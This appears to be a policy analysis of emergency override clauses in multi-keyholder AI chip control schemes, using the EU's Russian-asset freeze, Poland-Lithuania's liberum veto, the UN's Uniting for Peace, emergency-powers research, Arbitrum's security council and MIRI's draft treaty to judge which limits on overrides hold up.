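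Limiting the emergency powers can avoid this problem, but only under strict conditions. At these rates, abuse of the emergency powers has to be about 110 times less harmful than abuse of the full system for the override to add no more risk than already existed. Powers that weak may not be enough to handle the crisis. The limits also have to prevent officials from expanding their own powers. An official who may run only approved models, but may also replace a keyholder "for the duration of the emergency", in effect has the full powers.

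An override that could only impose restrictions would be safer still. Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can lower the limits on computation in an emergency but not raise them. The head can't use this power to start a forbidden run, but can't use it to start the search for a patch either.

The other possible fix is to require a trigger that people can check, so that the official can't simply announce an emergency. But a chip can't observe an attack on a hospital, and some triggers that look objective are easy to fake. If a chip unlocked whenever it lost contact with every keyholder, its owner could unlock it by unplugging the network cable.

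Someone would usually have to confirm the emergency. Suppose an independent monitor must do this before the official can act, and has a 5% chance of confirming a false emergency. When there is no emergency, the monitor works like a second official, and the risk of misuse is again about 0.3%. During a real emergency, the monitor confirms it and the risk returns to 5%, so an abuser who can't fake an emergency can wait for a real one. Requiring reliable confirmation is still worthwhile because it reduces the number of days on which abuse is possible, but it gives the least protection when people are distracted and frightened.

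### What an override does when nobody uses it

An override changes how keyholders and operators bargain, even if it is never used. In the earlier example, a run worth 100 needed the consent of all four keyholders, and they and the operator got 20 each. Suppose the operator could instead use an override to do the run, at a cost of 40 in lawsuits and lost goodwill. It could then get 60 without anyone's consent, so the five parties would bargain only over the other 40. Each keyholder would get 8, and the operator would get 68.

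Lower payments are a good result if the keyholders were only holding out for money, but they hurt a keyholder with a genuine grievance. If the run would do 30 worth of damage to one keyholder's country, a real veto would bring that country a payment of 44 in this model and leave it 14 better off. When an override is available, the country gets 8 and ends up 22 worse off. The override lowers the payment even if it is never used, so officials could truthfully report that they had never used it.

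Overrides also give people a reason to declare emergencies or cause them. An operator that expects a refusal can submit its request too late for the normal procedure to finish before the deadline. A refusal can also create an emergency. If keyholders decline to renew the license of a service that hospitals depend on, the coming shutdown is an emergency, so the override applies in the same situation in which the keyholders meant to use their veto.

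Each use probably also makes the next one easier, because lawyers can cite a precedent and officials have a procedure to follow. If that lowered the cost of using the override in the bargaining example from 40 to 10, each keyholder would get 2 instead of 8.

These effects are hard to measure because an unused override leaves no record, but the three cases that follow show what happened when members went around a veto. None of the three bodies had a rule labeled as a veto override when the trouble began. The EU used a clause about economic difficulties, Polish nobles used a medieval right of association, and UN members relied on the General Assembly's general powers. Leaving an override out of a chip scheme may therefore not be enough, because its members could look for one in the procedures for replacing lost keys or repairing faulty firmware.

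### The European Union and the Russian central bank's money

The EU first froze the Russian central bank's assets in 2022 through its ordinary sanctions. If any member government had refused to renew them, Russia could have taken the money back, and Hungary had threatened to refuse. On December 12, 2025, the Council of the EU, in which the member governments vote, froze the assets again under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 122 allows "measures appropriate to the economic situation", especially when energy or other products run short, and requires only a qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the measure. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, puts the frozen assets at about €210 billion and notes that the Council acted nine days after the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the measure.

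The vote also reversed the default, so the freeze now continues until a qualified majority ends it on a proposal from the Commission. One government can no longer release the money, but four governments with more than 35% of the EU's population can keep it frozen, and so can the Commission by proposing nothing. The majority and the Commission gained power at the expense of Hungary, Slovakia and the European Parliament, which has no vote under Article 122. Kreilinger found that, among national parliaments, only Finland's and Denmark's examined the proposal.

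Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze breaches the treaties. EU law judges a measure by its main purpose, and the treaties forbid the EU to use its economic powers to encroach on foreign policy, where unanimity is the rule. The new freeze repeats the old sanctions almost word for word, so it is hard to see how its main purpose could have changed from punishing Russia to protecting Europe's economy. The Council had never before adopted sanctions under Article 122. The article still accepts that supporting Ukraine was politically justified and that the majority had no realistic alternative.

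The Council argues that security and the economy can't be separated. It says that if Russia got its money back, it would intensify the war and its hybrid attacks on EU countries, further damaging economies that are already paying more for energy and buying more weapons. A commenter on the Verfassungsblog article adds that the EU's highest court has not yet interpreted the current version of the rule against encroachment, and that it has allowed other measures with foreign policy aims under ordinary EU powers. The reply was that such aims are allowed only when they are secondary.

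The Council's reasoning shows how a veto can create the emergency used to justify overriding it. The Council described a danger that Russia would recover the money, which was most likely to happen if a member refused to renew the sanctions.

Just Security's *The EU Discovers Emergency Powers* suggests that an emergency measure can be "unlawful but justified" if it meets four conditions: a real emergency, broad consensus, protection for vulnerable groups and a time limit. In the article's view, the €90 billion loan to Ukraine, which the EU financed without touching the Russian assets, meets these conditions. The freeze on those assets also had broad support, but it does worse on the time limit because it has a yearly review and no end date.

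Several challenges have reached the EU's courts. The Russian central bank sued on February 27, 2026 (Interfax's *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court*, 2026). Like Hungary, it argues, among other things, that the freeze needed unanimity. In October the court let 12 member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief join the case on the Council's side (the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России*, 2026). The bank has also challenged the loan to Ukraine, because the EU reserved the right to draw on the frozen assets to service it (Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets*).

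Hungary's own case may be more dangerous to the freeze than Russia's, because an outvoted member has a stronger claim. A Council document listed in the Austrian Parliament's *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26* (2026) records the case in March 2026, shortly before Orbán lost power. In November the new government dropped two related cases about military aid for Ukraine, according to РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС удовлетворил запрос Венгрии об отзыве жалоб по финансированию ВСУ* (2026), but there is no report that it has dropped this one. No court is known to have ruled on the freeze. Kreilinger expects that even if a court annulled it, the judges would probably leave its effects in place.

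A different Hungarian case shows another way to lose a veto. Hungary stood aside instead of blocking a 2024 decision on using profits from the frozen assets for Ukraine. The committee that spent the money then excluded Hungary from the vote on the first payment. Hungary sued, and on September 9, 2026, the court dismissed the case because it had no jurisdiction over political choices in foreign policy (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24* (2026)). A keyholder that signs a message standing aside would want to know whether it was also giving up its say over later decisions. The ruling also implies that the Council, by presenting the freeze as economic policy, avoided the veto but probably exposed the freeze to closer review by judges.

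The use of Article 122 fits the prediction that exceptions become routine. Kreilinger counts five regulations under it in the 12 years to 2022, six more in 2022 and 2023, and two in 2025. Just Security has a higher count of 22 since 2009, 17 of them after 2020. The article's uses also changed, from the pandemic and the energy shortage to up to €150 billion in loans for weapons, and then to freezing a central bank's assets. The earlier measures on the war's energy effects had time limits. But Europe also had more emergencies after 2020, so some of the increase would have happened anyway.

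Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta supported the freeze but reportedly put on record that it should not "constitute precedent" for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. Three days later the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, suggested using Article 122 again to lend the frozen money to Ukraine. Belgium, which hosts Euroclear, the company holding most of the assets, feared the legal and financial risks. Russia's central bank had just sued Euroclear in Moscow, and the company had around €17 billion in Russia, according to Fortune (2025). The plan failed, so the weaker power to freeze the money did not become a power to lend it, but this seems to have been due more to the opposition of a few governments than to the statement about precedent.

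Merz's threat may still have made it easier to get everyone's consent to the loan financed by EU bonds, but exempting Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia from the interest explains their consent at least as well.

Hungary never recovered its veto over the frozen assets, but it kept all its others. Kreilinger had warned that it might retaliate by blocking everything that needed unanimity. In late February 2026 the German foreign minister was again criticizing a Hungarian veto (RBC-Ukraine's *Germany says EU will not move forward with frozen Russian asset transfers* (2026)), and Hungary blocked Ukraine's membership talks until the Hungarian government changed. Hungary had also been blocking the talks before the freeze, so it is unclear how much of this was retaliation.

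### Poland-Lithuania's confederated parliaments

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth had one of the strongest vetoes of any state, and one of the most complete ways around it. From the mid-17th century, any deputy could end a session of its parliament, the Sejm, by objecting. The laws of a session counted as one unit, so the objection also canceled everything the session had already passed. Nobles defended this "liberum veto" (free veto) as a consequence of their equality. Each deputy answered to a local assembly, so outvoting him meant overruling his region.

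The liberum veto expanded by precedent. In 1652 a deputy objected only to continuing a session past its legal time limit. In 1669 another broke up a session before it had finished its work, and in 1688 a session collapsed before it had even elected its speaker. Of the about 150 parliaments that met between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws, 32 of them because of the veto. Under Augustus II, who died in 1733, 8 of 18 sessions passed laws, and only one did in the next 30 years. Russia and Prussia had discovered that they could stop any reform by bribing a deputy.

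Nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn league with a stated purpose that could act in place of the state. By the 18th century a parliament could turn itself into a confederation and decide by majority vote, and no single deputy could then break it up. Confederations were banned in 1717, but nobles kept forming them.

Reformers used a confederated parliament to pass the constitution of May 3, 1791, which abolished the liberum veto. But the country's neighbors had already used the same method against it. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to annex about 30% of its territory and demanded that its parliament consent. Under the normal rules, one deputy could have blocked this. When the parliament met in Warsaw in April 1773, with foreign troops in the city, a group led by Adam Poniński, who was in the pay of the three powers, turned it into a confederation.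 A deputy named Tadeusz Rejtan protested and is said to have lain down in a doorway to keep the others from leaving. His objection no longer had any legal force, and the parliament ratified the partition that September.

A refusal would probably not have saved the land, because foreign armies already occupied it. But the confederation gave the three powers legal consent, which they had wanted enough to pay for. In 1793 a second confederated parliament, meeting at Grodno under Russian and Prussian pressure, ratified another partition.

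The override gave power to whoever could assemble a majority, by persuasion in 1791 and by money and troops in 1773 and 1793. Russia benefited most because it could use both the veto and the override. It bribed deputies to veto reforms and used confederations to pass what it wanted, including a 1768 law that protected the liberum veto for important matters. In a chip scheme, a keyholder that also controlled the override could likewise refuse everyone else's runs and approve its own.

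Each confederation was temporary, and the veto returned when it dissolved. The 1791 constitution abolished the veto, but in 1792 opponents of the constitution formed their own confederation and overthrew it with the backing of a Russian army. By 1795 Poland-Lithuania no longer existed.

### Uniting for Peace

The UN's way around the Security Council veto carries much weaker powers than the Council's own. In June 1950 the Council could support South Korea against a North Korean invasion only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegate returned in August and blocked further action. On November 3, at the urging of the United States, the General Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution by 52 votes to 5, with two abstentions.

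Under this resolution, if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from dealing with a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter itself. Either the Council or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session, which can meet within 24 hours. The Council's vote to call a session is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. The Assembly can then recommend collective action, including armed force in response to aggression.

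When a veto blocks the UN Security Council, the General Assembly can only recommend action. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed Council resolutions calling for an end to the attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal. The Assembly met in an emergency session, called for a ceasefire and created the first armed UN peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew, largely because of American financial pressure. That November the Assembly also called on the Soviet Union to withdraw its troops from Hungary, and the Soviet Union ignored it. Russia also ignored the Assembly in March 2022, when 141 countries demanded that it leave Ukraine.

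The Soviet Union argued that the UN Charter leaves action on peace and security to the Security Council. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that the Council's responsibility for peace is primary but not exclusive. The court said the General Assembly could organize peacekeepers with the host country's consent, but only the Council could order states to take enforcement action. The Soviet Union still refused to pay for the force in Egypt.

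The countries that create an override can't be sure of controlling it 50 years later. At first the new procedure strengthened the United States, whose allies dominated the Assembly, but the majority changed as dozens of former colonies joined the UN. In 1997 members called an emergency session on Israeli settlement building after the United States had vetoed two resolutions about it, and they have reopened that session many times since.

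The veto survived intact. Permanent members have cast most of their vetoes since 1950, and only the Council can impose binding sanctions or authorize force against a state that refuses to comply. Uniting for Peace is the best example of an emergency route that didn't replace the normal one, seemingly because it grants so little power. It could work only because governments that agreed with the Assembly could send their own soldiers, but a recommendation wouldn't help an operator whose chips are locked.

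## Which limits on an emergency override hold up in practice?

Uniting for Peace has stayed within its limits largely because the General Assembly has no troops of its own. An override for locked chips would grant real power, so its limits would have to hold against someone trying to get around them. Limits on what an official can do seem to hold better than limits on when or for how long the official may act, because governments can easily stretch the definition of an emergency or extend a deadline. Most of the evidence comes from national constitutions and American law. The closest match to a chip scheme is a group of blockchain networks in which a few people hold cryptographic keys that can override the normal vote.

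### Emergencies and democratic decline

Governments often declare states of emergency. In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) counted at least 137 countries that had one or more between 1985 and 2014, some after natural disasters and others during political turmoil.

Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75%. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, the later figure would raise it to 3.5%. Lührmann and Rooney used ratings by more than 3,000 country experts to identify 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down, and they allowed for other influences such as economic development and inequality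 (*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, Good Authority, 2019).

These figures don't show that emergency powers caused the decline. A leader who already means to dismantle a democracy has a reason to declare an emergency, and a coup attempt can cause both the emergency and the decline. Lührmann and Rooney's comparison with a fever partly reflects this, because a fever is a symptom as well as a danger. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey's government declared an emergency and used it to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. Nobody can know how many it would have punished under ordinary law.

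Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, found that repression generally rose substantially after governments in 79 countries declared an emergency. The declarations may not have caused the increase, since a government that wants to repress people may declare an emergency for that purpose.

For someone designing an override, though, a selection effect is almost as worrying as a causal one. If emergency powers mainly attract leaders who already want to abuse them, an override for AI chips would probably attract the same people.

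### Separating who declares from who acts

In the Roman Republic, a consul appointed another man as dictator, usually at the Senate's request, so nobody could give himself emergency powers. The dictator had to step down within six months. The arrangement worked for about 300 years, but Sulla and Caesar later took the office without a fixed term, when they had armies and the Senate could not refuse them.

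According to the Comparative Constitutions Project's *State of Emergency* (2011), about half of the constitutions with emergency provisions either required no approval for an emergency declaration or didn't say who had to give it. Another 27% required approval by the first chamber of the legislature, and 15% required approval by both chambers.

Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether such requirements matter. They treat an emergency as harder to declare if other bodies must consent and only certain events can justify it. Where declaring was easier, governments declared more emergencies over natural disasters, but no more over political turmoil. The requirements therefore seem to restrain governments least when abuse is most likely. Still, constitutional rules have some effect. Countries with no emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies significantly more often, and even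 governments that took power in military coups seemed to respect constitutional constraints.

Governments can also ignore the procedure. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 (13%) as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because governments skip a step they find too demanding, or simply because a longer procedure offers more ways to break it.

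A chip that counts signatures would prevent an official from skipping a step. It wouldn't help if the official could choose or dismiss the person who declares the emergency, and a government blocked by the chip would look for another way in, such as the procedure for replacing a lost key.

### An American expiry date that rarely ends anything

Automatic expiry is meant to stop a temporary power from becoming permanent. The US Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after discovering that four emergencies, the earliest from 1933, were still in force. Under the act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress could also end one at any time by a majority vote of both chambers, without the president's signature.

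Congress lost the second power in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress can't make legally binding decisions without presenting them to the president. Congress amended the act two years later, so ending an emergency now takes a resolution the president can veto. Overriding that veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A president with the support of 34 of the 100 senators can therefore keep an emergency going even if everyone else in Congress votes to end it.

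On February 15, 2019, President Trump declared an emergency over what his proclamation called a "border security and humanitarian crisis" (quoted in Weitzman 2021). Congress had just refused him most of the money he wanted for a border wall. The House voted to end the emergency in February and the Senate did so in March, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. Congress passed another resolution that autumn, Trump vetoed it, and the Senate failed to override him. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it in January 2021.

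The expiry date has worked little better, because the person who holds the powers decides whether to renew them. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents of both parties have renewed it every year since. By 2025 more than 40 emergencies were in force. Most of them are the legal basis for sanctions that few members of Congress want to lift, so the number overstates the abuse. But it shows how easily an annual renewal becomes routine. Congress has ended one emergency, which was over COVID-19, in April 2023. Biden signed that measure a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

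Politicians can also suspend deadlines. The act sets deadlines, in calendar days, for bringing a resolution against an emergency to a vote. In March 2025 the House majority adopted a rule that no remaining day of that year's session would count as a calendar day for the emergency behind new tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, so the deadline for a vote never arrived.

A chip with its own clock would resist that trick, and an emergency permission could expire the way an operating license does. But expiry protects the keyholders only if someone other than the official who used the override decides whether to renew the permission.

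### Ackerman's rising majorities

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator", which would require increasingly large majorities to extend a state of emergency. Under the plan in *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), a president could act alone only until the legislature could meet. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. South Africa's constitution has a similar rule with fewer steps. A majority of the National Assembly can extend an emergency once, and every later extension needs 60%.

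At the top of Ackerman's escalator, a minority of 21 members in a 100-seat legislature can end an emergency by refusing to renew it. In the American system, a minority can instead prolong an emergency, because 34 senators can prevent Congress from ending it.

The escalator would suit a chip scheme in which four of five keyholders must normally sign. The first two renewals would take three signatures, since three of five is both the smallest majority and exactly 60%. Later renewals would take four, the same as an ordinary request, so after a few months the official would find it no easier than anyone else to get access to the chips.

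Requiring renewal votes can end an override during a real emergency. If each keyholder has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing each renewal, there is a 30% chance that at least one of the six votes in a year fails.

Tribe and Gudridge (2004) criticized Ackerman's plan in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, objecting to any separate constitutional regime for emergencies. Vermeule (2011), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argued that Ackerman's remedies would fail for the same reasons that made them seem necessary. For example, Ackerman wanted Congress to adopt the escalator as an ordinary law, but a majority frightened enough to give a president whatever he asks for could also repeal that law. Chip designers could make repeal harder by requiring more signatures to change the renewal rule than to renew an override.

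The escalator also gives little protection in the first weeks. Ackerman was worried about governments that detain people without trial for months or years, and a rising threshold can end such detentions. But a training run may finish before the first vote.

### Limiting the acts themselves

A closed list of permitted uses is meant to stop an official from using an attack on hospitals as an excuse to train a new model. Such lists fail when they include a vague item or when people keep adding to them. A third of the constitutions in the Comparative Constitutions Project's survey allowed an emergency over "general danger", and *Contracting for Catastrophe* notes that constitutions have added more grounds over time, which makes an emergency easier to declare. The EU used a clause on economic difficulties to freeze a central bank's assets, which shows that even an old list can take on new meanings.

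A closed list of permitted uses can't cover emergencies that nobody foresaw, which are what an override is for. Designers could write the list in terms a chip can check, such as a named model and a maximum number of chips, but keyholders who can describe a use that exactly could sign a permit for it in advance.

Another approach is to let the official stop things but not start them. ENS, a system that gives readable names to accounts on the Ethereum blockchain, has a security council that can cancel proposals ENS voters have approved. The council can't pass proposals of its own, so someone who captured it couldn't use it to take the organization's money. They could still cancel every proposal, including one to abolish the council, as ENS warns in its documentation, so the software lets anyone remove the council's power after two years. Unlike the American expiry date, this one doesn't depend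 on the consent of the people who hold the power.

An emergency override that can only stop runs is still a veto, so its holder can use it to obstruct the other parties. It also can't start a run that is urgently needed.

Excluding irreversible acts from an override addresses the weakness of every time limit, because an official can do something permanent before the limit expires. In a 2026 comparison of countries where democracy had eroded, the Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government used emergency measures in 2018 and 2019, followed by a constitutional change, to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. The constitution required the state's consent to such a change. The central government had already taken over the state's powers under emergency rule, so it supplied the consent itself. India's Supreme Court upheld the result in 2023.

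An emergency override for AI compute should not allow acts such as releasing a model's weights, replacing a keyholder or deleting logs. A ban on all irreversible acts would go too far. It would even rule out telling hospitals about a flaw in their software, since that information can't be taken back and may also alert attackers. The designers would therefore have to list the forbidden acts, and they might miss some.

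### A public record and later review

Officials may hesitate to abuse an override if they expect to answer for it afterwards. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments were less likely to declare emergencies in election years, and attributed this to governments believing that emergencies are unpopular.

Review can also determine whether an emergency power survives the crisis. In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen studied such powers at the UN Security Council, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the EU. He argues that a power's survival depends largely on who wins the public argument over whether it was proportionate. The power becomes normal if its defenders win, and members contain it if its critics win.

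The WHO's emergency actions have drawn both approval and criticism. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, it advised travelers to avoid places such as Toronto without the affected governments' consent. Most people thought it had acted well, and in 2005 its members wrote similar powers into the international health rules. In 2009 it declared a swine flu pandemic that turned out milder than many had feared. It had kept the names of its emergency advisers secret, and critics suspected that drug companies had influenced the advisers. The WHO later began publishing their names.

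The UN Security Council provided independent review of its terrorism sanctions only after an outside court had used its own powers. After 2001 the Council expanded a list of suspected terrorists whose assets every country had to freeze, and the people on it had no hearing. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU's measures against one of them, Yassin Kadi, because he had been unable to defend himself. The next year the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list.

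These are only a few cases, and people judged proportionality after they knew how the crisis had turned out. An override may therefore be more likely to become permanent after a successful use than after a failed one, even if the official took the same risk in each case. For a chip scheme, reviewers would need a log that the official can't edit and the power to suspend the override, but their review would still come too late to undo a dangerous training run.

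### Twelve keys at Arbitrum

Arbitrum is a blockchain network that handles transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results on Ethereum. People who hold its tokens vote on changes to its software, and a change normally takes at least 42 days. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* also provides for a Security Council of 12 elected members, any nine of whom can change the software immediately. They may do this only in "a true security emergency" and must afterwards publish what they did and why.

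Any four council members can block an emergency action by refusing to approve it. The constitution therefore recommends electing no more than three members connected with any one organization, so that no organization has a veto. Token holders elect half the council each year and can vote to reduce or abolish its powers.

This override is much stricter than one held by one or two officials. If each member independently had a 10% chance of failing, misuse would pass about once in six million attempts, and 2.6% of legitimate requests would fail. If members took six hours on average to answer, the ninth answer would arrive after 7.6 hours, about as long as the fourth of five in the earlier example. Despite needing nine signatures, the council is fast because it can skip the 42-day procedure. A similar council would help a chip scheme only if the normal procedure included a long review that the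 council could skip.

The members can fail together because they all rely on the same people to prepare what they sign. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, by disguising a transaction on its signers' screens so that they would approve it. Requiring more signers would not have helped if they had all seen the same false display.

Arbitrum's council used its powers at least twice in 2026. On April 18, thieves took $292 million from Kelp DAO, a separate project, and moved some of it to Arbitrum. The council froze about $71 million two days later, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly replaced part of the network's software with a version that could act in the name of any account, moved the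 stolen money out of the thieves' account, and restored the original software, all in a single operation. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could release the money.

The freeze was popular, but it stretched the council's mandate. The constitution's example of an emergency is a serious flaw that threatens one of Arbitrum's own networks, but in this case the network had worked as designed. In replies to the announcement, several people who approved of the freeze asked the council to publish criteria for using this power again. One pointed out that nothing stops the council from impersonating accounts for purposes other than recovering stolen money.

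Investigators suspected North Korean hackers, so people with old court judgments against North Korea soon claimed the frozen funds. A court order of May 1 stopped Arbitrum from moving the money. A week later, 91% of the votes in an early-stage ballot favored releasing it to a recovery effort (The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026)). A judge then allowed the vote and the transfer to go ahead, but the court's restrictions would still apply once the receiving company had the money (yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*). The rest of the procedure would take at least another 30 days, according to Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO granted liability reprieve in North Korea asset forfeiture case*. A court might likewise order an official who could override locked chips to use that power, or not to use it.

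The second use was much closer to the council's purpose. A second *Security Council Emergency Action* report, from May 2026, describes a flaw that would have let anyone disable the procedure token holders use to change the core software. The council blocked the one instruction that could do this. It acted 66 hours after learning of the flaw, which was soon enough because any such instruction had to wait seven days before taking effect. Reviewing the problem and preparing the fix took nearly all of that time. Collecting the signatures then took no more than 40 minutes, so faster signing would hardly have helped.

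A proposal on the voting site Tally also changed Arbitrum's council to meet requirements published by L2BEAT, which rates networks by how much they still depend on people who can override the software. For L2BEAT's highest rating, a council may intervene immediately only over errors that the blockchain can prove, such as two parts of the software giving different results when they should agree. This condition is hard to fake, but it works only because all the evidence is inside the system, which would not be true of an attack on a hospital.

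The council is good evidence that a group can hold powerful keys, act within days and submit to elections. It is weaker evidence that rivals could do the same, because the council's members and voters all want the network to succeed, and hardly anyone besides the thief wanted the stolen money left where it was.

### The thirty-day clause in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues combines several of these safeguards in its thirty-day clause. If "inaction poses a security risk", the clause lets the Director-General, who heads the technical body, change certain limits before the United States and China have approved the change.

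The clause is evidently meant only for tightening the limits, and the examples above assumed as much, but its wording covers any "time-sensitive changes" to the thresholds for computation, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. This is probably a drafting slip, since Scher and colleagues say elsewhere that relaxing the thresholds requires the council's consensus. But a Director-General could use the wording to loosen the limits, arguing that inaction poses a security risk when, say, a country outside the agreement is about to overtake its members.

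The agreement bans training runs above an upper threshold, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve any other run above a lower threshold of 10^22 operations. If the Director-General raised only the upper threshold, a large run would still need the inspectors' approval. Raising both thresholds far enough would let the run proceed without anyone's approval.

A thirty-day override would be long enough to train a model far above the current ban threshold of 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in about three hours, and in thirty days they could perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations, more than 250 times the limit. The new model would still exist after the old thresholds returned.

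The clause doesn't prevent the Director-General from making the same change again on day 31. The council can dismiss the Director-General, but only by consensus, so a country that benefited from the change could block the dismissal. The draft also leaves unclear whether a country can use its general veto over the technical body during the thirty days. Allowing the veto would let either country cancel an emergency restriction within hours, while suspending it would leave both unable to stop a dangerous relaxation in time.

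Even tightening the limits could have irreversible results. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds them without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, and it lets members take "Protective Actions" against such projects, including sabotage and military strikes. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. In an emergency, however, a member may skip sanctions and other milder steps, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. If the Director-General lowered a threshold overnight, a training run that was legal the day before could become grounds for a military strike on a data center.

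A redraft could close most of these gaps.

| Gap in the clause | What a redraft would need |
|---|---|
| It allows any change | Permission only to lower the computation thresholds, lower the cluster size that needs monitoring, or widen the research restrictions |
| It doesn't bar repetition | No second change over the same danger without the council's approval, and a yearly cap on days under emergency limits |
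| The timing of the veto is unclear | Neither country can cancel the change alone during the thirty days, but both together can end it at any time |
| Lawful work can become a violation overnight | Operators must pause at once but may keep their saved progress, and breaking only the new limit doesn't justify force until the council has approved it |
| It requires no explanation | Written reasons and evidence within a day, and an outside review before the council votes |

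Operators would have to pause immediately. A data center with 100,000 chips could finish the largest run the agreement allows in about three hours, so even a one-day grace period would defeat the purpose.
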